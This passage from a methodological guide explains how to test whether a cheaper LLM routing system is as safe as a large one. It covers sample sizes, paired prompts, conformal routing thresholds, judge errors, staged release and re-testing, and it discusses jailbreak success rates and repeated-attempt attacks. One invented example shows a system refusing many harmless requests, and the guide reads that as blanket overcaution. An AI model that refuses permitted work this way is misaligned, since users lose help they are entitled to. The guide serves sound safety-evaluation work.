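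The choice of margin can decide whether a model passes. In *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, Patodiya (2026) compared coding models on a laptop. A 3B model solved 366 of 542 tasks, and a heavily compressed 7B model solved 363. The 90% interval for the 3B model's lead ran from −2.40 to +3.51 percentage points, so the 3B model passed with a margin of 3 points but would have failed with a margin of 2. Patodiya reports choosing the 3-point margin after seeing the data, which makes the pass less convincing.

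### How many harmful prompts the test needs

Suppose both systems really comply with the same share of harmful requests, c, and each receives its own random sample of prompts. The number of prompts per system is about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2c(1 − c) / m²

where m is the margin. The 1.645 comes from a one-sided 5% test, which has a 5% chance of passing a system whose true increase equals the margin. The 0.842 comes from 80% power, which means that an equally safe system passes four times in five.

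With a compliance rate of 5% and a margin of 2 points, n is 6.18 × 0.095 / 0.0004, or about 1,470 prompts per system. Halving the margin quadruples the required number of prompts, so the 1-point margin in the running example requires about 5,900 per system.

Running the same prompts through both systems reduces the number of prompts needed from n to n × (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two systems' results. Sharing prompts removes the chance that one system gets harder prompts than the other, which matters because some prompts elicit harmful output from almost any model and others from none.

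*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measured this saving in 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard. The median comparison needed 2.15 times fewer prompts, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. At the median, 5,900 prompts would fall to about 2,700. But the leaderboard measures accuracy, so an operator should run a pilot to estimate ρ for harmful answers.

The analysis then depends on the prompts where the systems differ. Suppose an operator runs 3,000 harmful prompts through both. Both systems comply with 90 of them, only the large model complies with another 60, and only the cheaper system complies with another 75. The large model's compliance rate is 5% and the cheaper system's is 5.5%. The standard error of the difference is about √(60 + 75) / 3,000, or 0.39 points, so the upper limit on the increase is 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.39 = 1.14 points. If the operator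 allows an increase of at most 1 point, the cheaper system fails, even though the measured increase is only half a point. If the number of prompts that only the cheaper system complied with had been 66 instead of 75, the upper limit would be 0.82 points and it would pass.

Two mistakes make a test look larger than it is. Some textbook formulas include the variation in only one system's results, and Kotawala shows that multiplying the result of such a formula by 1 − ρ gives 515 prompts in a case that needs 1,028. Operators may also count near-copies as separate prompts. If an operator writes ten versions of each of 600 requests, and the differences between the systems correlate at 0.3 within each group of ten, the 6,000 prompts provide about as much information as 1,600 unrelated ones.

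If a system gives no harmful answers in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of harmful answers is about 3/n. A system that gives none in 300 trials could still give harmful answers about 1% of the time.

A pilot can rule out a bad candidate much sooner. The small model in the running example complies with 20% of harmful requests, and testing each system on 100 prompts would usually be enough to show that the small model's compliance rate is more than one percentage point higher.

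### Collect the requests

The test needs harmful requests, harmless requests that sound alarming, and a sample of ordinary traffic. The operator should include long conversations, jailbreaks and each major language its customers use.

Someone who knows the operator's policy should check that answering each "harmful" prompt would break it, because otherwise the test can count useful, permitted answers as harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe a published set of 160 harmful prompts that includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They reviewed the set's ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two prompts that were clearly allowed.

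Each category of harm needs its own sample. Pal used about 80 prompts per category, which gave confidence intervals of up to 11 points either way. With a 5% compliance rate and a 5-point margin, the formula above gives about 235 prompts per category for each system. But if an equally safe system has an independent 80% chance of passing each of five categories, it will pass all five only a third of the time. About 430 prompts per category would raise its chance of passing all five to 80%.

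The operator should also reserve some whole categories of requests for the final test and keep them from the people who train and tune the router, guard and thresholds. Testing on a random split of familiar requests would have hidden how much worse SCRouter's probe did on new sources.

### Set the router's threshold

Developers commonly choose a router threshold that performs well enough on a validation set, without allowing for the possibility that it performed well there by chance. *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) describes a design, called a conformal gate, that makes this allowance.

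The system routes between Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-4, which costs 24.5 times as much per question. A small classifier uses an embedding of each question to estimate the probability that Mixtral's answer will be adequate. An answer counts as inadequate, or a "failure", only if Mixtral gets the question wrong and GPT-4 gets it right, because sending a question to Mixtral loses nothing when both models would get it wrong.

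Uddin and Bauer then calibrate the threshold on a separate set of questions. For every possible threshold, they count the questions that would go to Mixtral and the failures among them, and calculate an upper confidence limit on the true failure rate. They choose the lowest threshold at which this limit is no higher than the allowed rate. For example, a threshold that routes 200 questions to Mixtral, with 50 failures, has a failure rate of 25% and a 90% upper limit of about 29%, so it would qualify if the allowed rate were 30%. The failure rate on new questions from the same mix should then stay within the allowed rate with at least 90% probability.

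| Test and allowed failure rate | Method | Questions sent to Mixtral | Failures among them | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, 30% | Conformal gate | 36.7% | 28.0% | 35% |
| School maths, 30% | Ordinary tuning | 59.6% | 31.7% | 58% |
| General knowledge, 20% | Conformal gate | 90.3% | 19.1% | 87% |
| General knowledge, 20% | Ordinary tuning | 92.6% | 19.6% | 90% |

Ordinary tuning exceeded the allowed failure rate on maths by 1.7 points, which Uddin and Bauer call their key finding. But the result comes from one split of the data, with roughly 670 routed test questions, so an excess of that size is within ordinary sampling error. The argument for the gate depends more on its design than on this result. The allowed rates are also high. Sending every maths question to Mixtral would have produced a 35.4% failure rate, so the gate reduced failures by about 7 points and gave up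 most of the saving.

The guarantee also requires the failure rate to fall steadily as the threshold rises. Otherwise, searching through many thresholds gives many chances to find one that passes by luck. Uddin and Bauer checked this and found that the rate fell in more than 99% of steps on both datasets.

An operator could use the same method to limit harmful output by counting a failure whenever the small model gives a harmful answer and the large one would have given a safe one. It would have to calibrate on harmful requests alone. If it calibrated on all traffic and 1% of requests were harmful, a small model that complied with every harmful request would add only about one percentage point to the failure rate. To support a 1% limit on failures with 90% confidence, at least 230 harmful calibration requests must also go to the small model without a failure.

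Uddin and Bauer give a quick check on whether a gate can work at all:

C = (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα)

Here π is the share of requests that the small model can safely take, and α is the allowed failure rate. The gate needs a threshold at which it is at least C times as likely to pass a safe request to the small model as an unsafe one. The researchers consider a C above 2 typically out of reach for a simple classifier like theirs. In the running example, if the small model complies with every request that the large one would, π is 85% for harmful requests, and an α of 1% makes C about 17. That operator would do better to send every request it recognises as harmful to the large model.

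The guarantee no longer holds when traffic changes. Suppose 90% of the requests sent to the small model are easy, with a 10% failure rate, and the rest are hard, with a 60% failure rate. The overall failure rate is 15%. If the hard share rises to 30%, the overall rate rises to 25% and exceeds a 20% limit, although neither the gate nor the models have changed. The operator would have to recalibrate on recent requests with new labels. Even with stable traffic, the limit applies to the average, so the system can fail much more often on one subject than on another.

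### Run every model, then the whole system

The operator should send the harmful and borderline prompts directly to every model that a request can reach, including any fallback used only after a flag or a usage limit.

It should then send all the prompts through the complete system, with the real system prompt, precision, length limits, batch sizes, guard and retry rules. Pal recommends using the same word-selection rules for every model, keeping the same provider for rented models, and repeating hosted runs at least three times, because hosted models can answer the same prompt differently.

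The number of attempts per prompt must match as well. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported an 89% success rate for one attack and 31% for another. The first figure came from choosing the best of 392 answers to each prompt, and the second from a single answer.

When Llama 2 was tested at different randomness settings, the success rate on a single attempt stayed near 20% across most settings, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random. A cheaper system could therefore match the large model on single attempts and still be weaker against a user who keeps pressing "regenerate". An operator that offers a regenerate button should test repeated attempts separately.

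### Label the answers

Judge errors can create a difference between two equally safe systems. If a judge catches a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, then

reported rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge labels 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed attacks as successful for one system, but 90% and 30% for the other.

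Differences in the judge's error rates between the two systems can easily distort the comparison by more than a margin of one or two points. Suppose both systems comply with 5% of harmful requests and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers from each. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of the large model's harmless answers and 5% of the small one's, the measured compliance rates will be 6.4% for the large model and 9.25% for the small one.

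An operator that knows s and f can reverse the formula:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

Correcting for a judge's errors requires separate error rates for each system. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw labels from two LLM judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared pair of error rates widened those gaps to 33 and 22 points. Another method, calibrated separately for each model, put Gemma ahead, but by too much (13 to 15 points). The judges were exceptionally poor at grading Gemma's biology answers, and no correction made the comparison accurate.

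Adding another judge helps only if the judges make different mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people label 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The people labelled only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced selection of these replies, four other judges were right little more than half the time. They sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label, so agreement between judges doesn't prove that a label is right. Replies from smaller models were slightly harder to judge. The selection left out the obvious refusals, so the judges would be more accurate in a complete test.

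Two judges can label every answer. People who don't know which system wrote each answer then label all those that either judge flags, plus a random sample of those that both judges pass. The human review removes most false alarms, and the random sample reveals what both judges miss.

That sample needs to be large. If people read 300 passed answers from each system and find none harmful, up to about 1% of the rest could be harmful, which is as much as the whole margin. Finding none in 1,500 reduces this to 0.2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends confidence intervals that include uncertainty from both the human-labelled sample and the test itself.

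### Report harm, refusals, quality and energy together

The table shows invented results for a cheaper system that would look excellent on harm and energy alone.

| Measure | Large model | Cheaper system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 5% | 3% |
| Borderline harmless requests refused | 4% | 15% |
| Ordinary requests refused | 1% | 6% |
| Tasks completed | 90% | 80% |
| Energy per request (units) | 20 | 7 |
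| Energy per completed task (units) | 22.2 | 8.75 |

In the running example, the cheaper system would prevent 20 harmful answers but refuse 4,950 more harmless requests. When harm falls while refusals of both borderline and ordinary requests rise, the system has probably become more cautious about everything without getting better at recognising danger.

An average can also hide one bad category. In Pal's jailbreak test, Qwen2.5 7B complied with 51% of requests overall, but with 76% of those about fraud and 25% of those close to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An operator that tested only the weapons requests would have badly underestimated the problem. The report should give the change and its confidence interval for every category, including those that improved.

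Energy figures that ignore failed answers can make a useless model look efficient. In Patodiya's study, one compressed version of a 3B model used 317 millijoules per token, close to the 294 used by a better version. But it solved only 7 of the 542 tasks, so it used 4,708 joules per solved task, while the better version used 69. In a live service, the warning sign is energy per request falling while requests per completed task rise.

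The operator should also alternate the two systems while measuring energy. When Patodiya repeated a test of one file, the answers were identical, but the typical writing speed changed by almost 24%. If one system always runs first, a change in the machine's condition could look like a difference between the systems.

### Release to part of the traffic

If a cheaper system passes its pre-release tests, the operator can give it to a small share of users and keep the rest on the old one. Assigning each user, rather than each request, to a system keeps every conversation on one system and lets the operator count retries properly. Before the release, the operator should decide which results would make it switch back.

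This stage works well for measuring common events but poorly for rare ones. If the old system refuses 2% of ordinary requests, about 2,400 requests per system are enough to test a 1-percentage-point margin. If 1% of requests are harmful, the operator would need about 590,000 requests per system to collect the 5,900 harmful ones required to test a margin of the same size.

Labelling everything the guard flags helps reviewers find harmful answers more efficiently, but not the ones the guard misses. Suppose the guard from the running example, which catches 80% of harmful requests and flags 2% of harmless ones, checks 100,000 requests without blocking any, and flags 2,780. If reviewers also read 3,000 of the other 97,220 answers and find none harmful, as many as 97 harmful answers could remain unseen, far more than the margin of ten. Live monitoring therefore can't replace the test on harmful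 prompts, though it can reveal a serious failure or a new kind of request.

Checking the results every day also makes an alarm or a pass by chance more likely. The operator can set the dates of its formal comparisons in advance or use a sequential test, which remains valid however often someone looks. In Kotawala's leaderboard data, such a test roughly doubled the threshold for declaring a difference. The operator should investigate even a single severe answer, such as working instructions for a weapon, without waiting for a statistical test.

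Between formal comparisons, the operator can watch for signs that its earlier results no longer apply. These include changes in the mix of subjects or languages, the router's scores, the share of requests that reach each model, and how often people overturn the judges' labels.

### Repeat after each update

A new version of a model, router, guard or system prompt can change the results, and so can a provider's update to a rented model. A change that improves one measure may not improve the others. GPT-5.2 Instant, for example, did better than its predecessor in OpenAI's mental health tests but worse on jailbreaks.

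Keeping the old prompts lets the operator compare versions directly. The operator should also add new prompts each time, because developers who repeatedly fix failures on one set will gradually tune the system to those prompts. If the judge changes, the new judge has to relabel the old answers, or a change in labelling could look like a change in safety.

Developers should also test each version against the original comparison system, not only against the previous version. If each update is allowed to add one percentage point to the compliance rate, five updates could all pass and together raise it from 5% to 10%. In the running example, that would double the number of harmful answers from 50 to 100.
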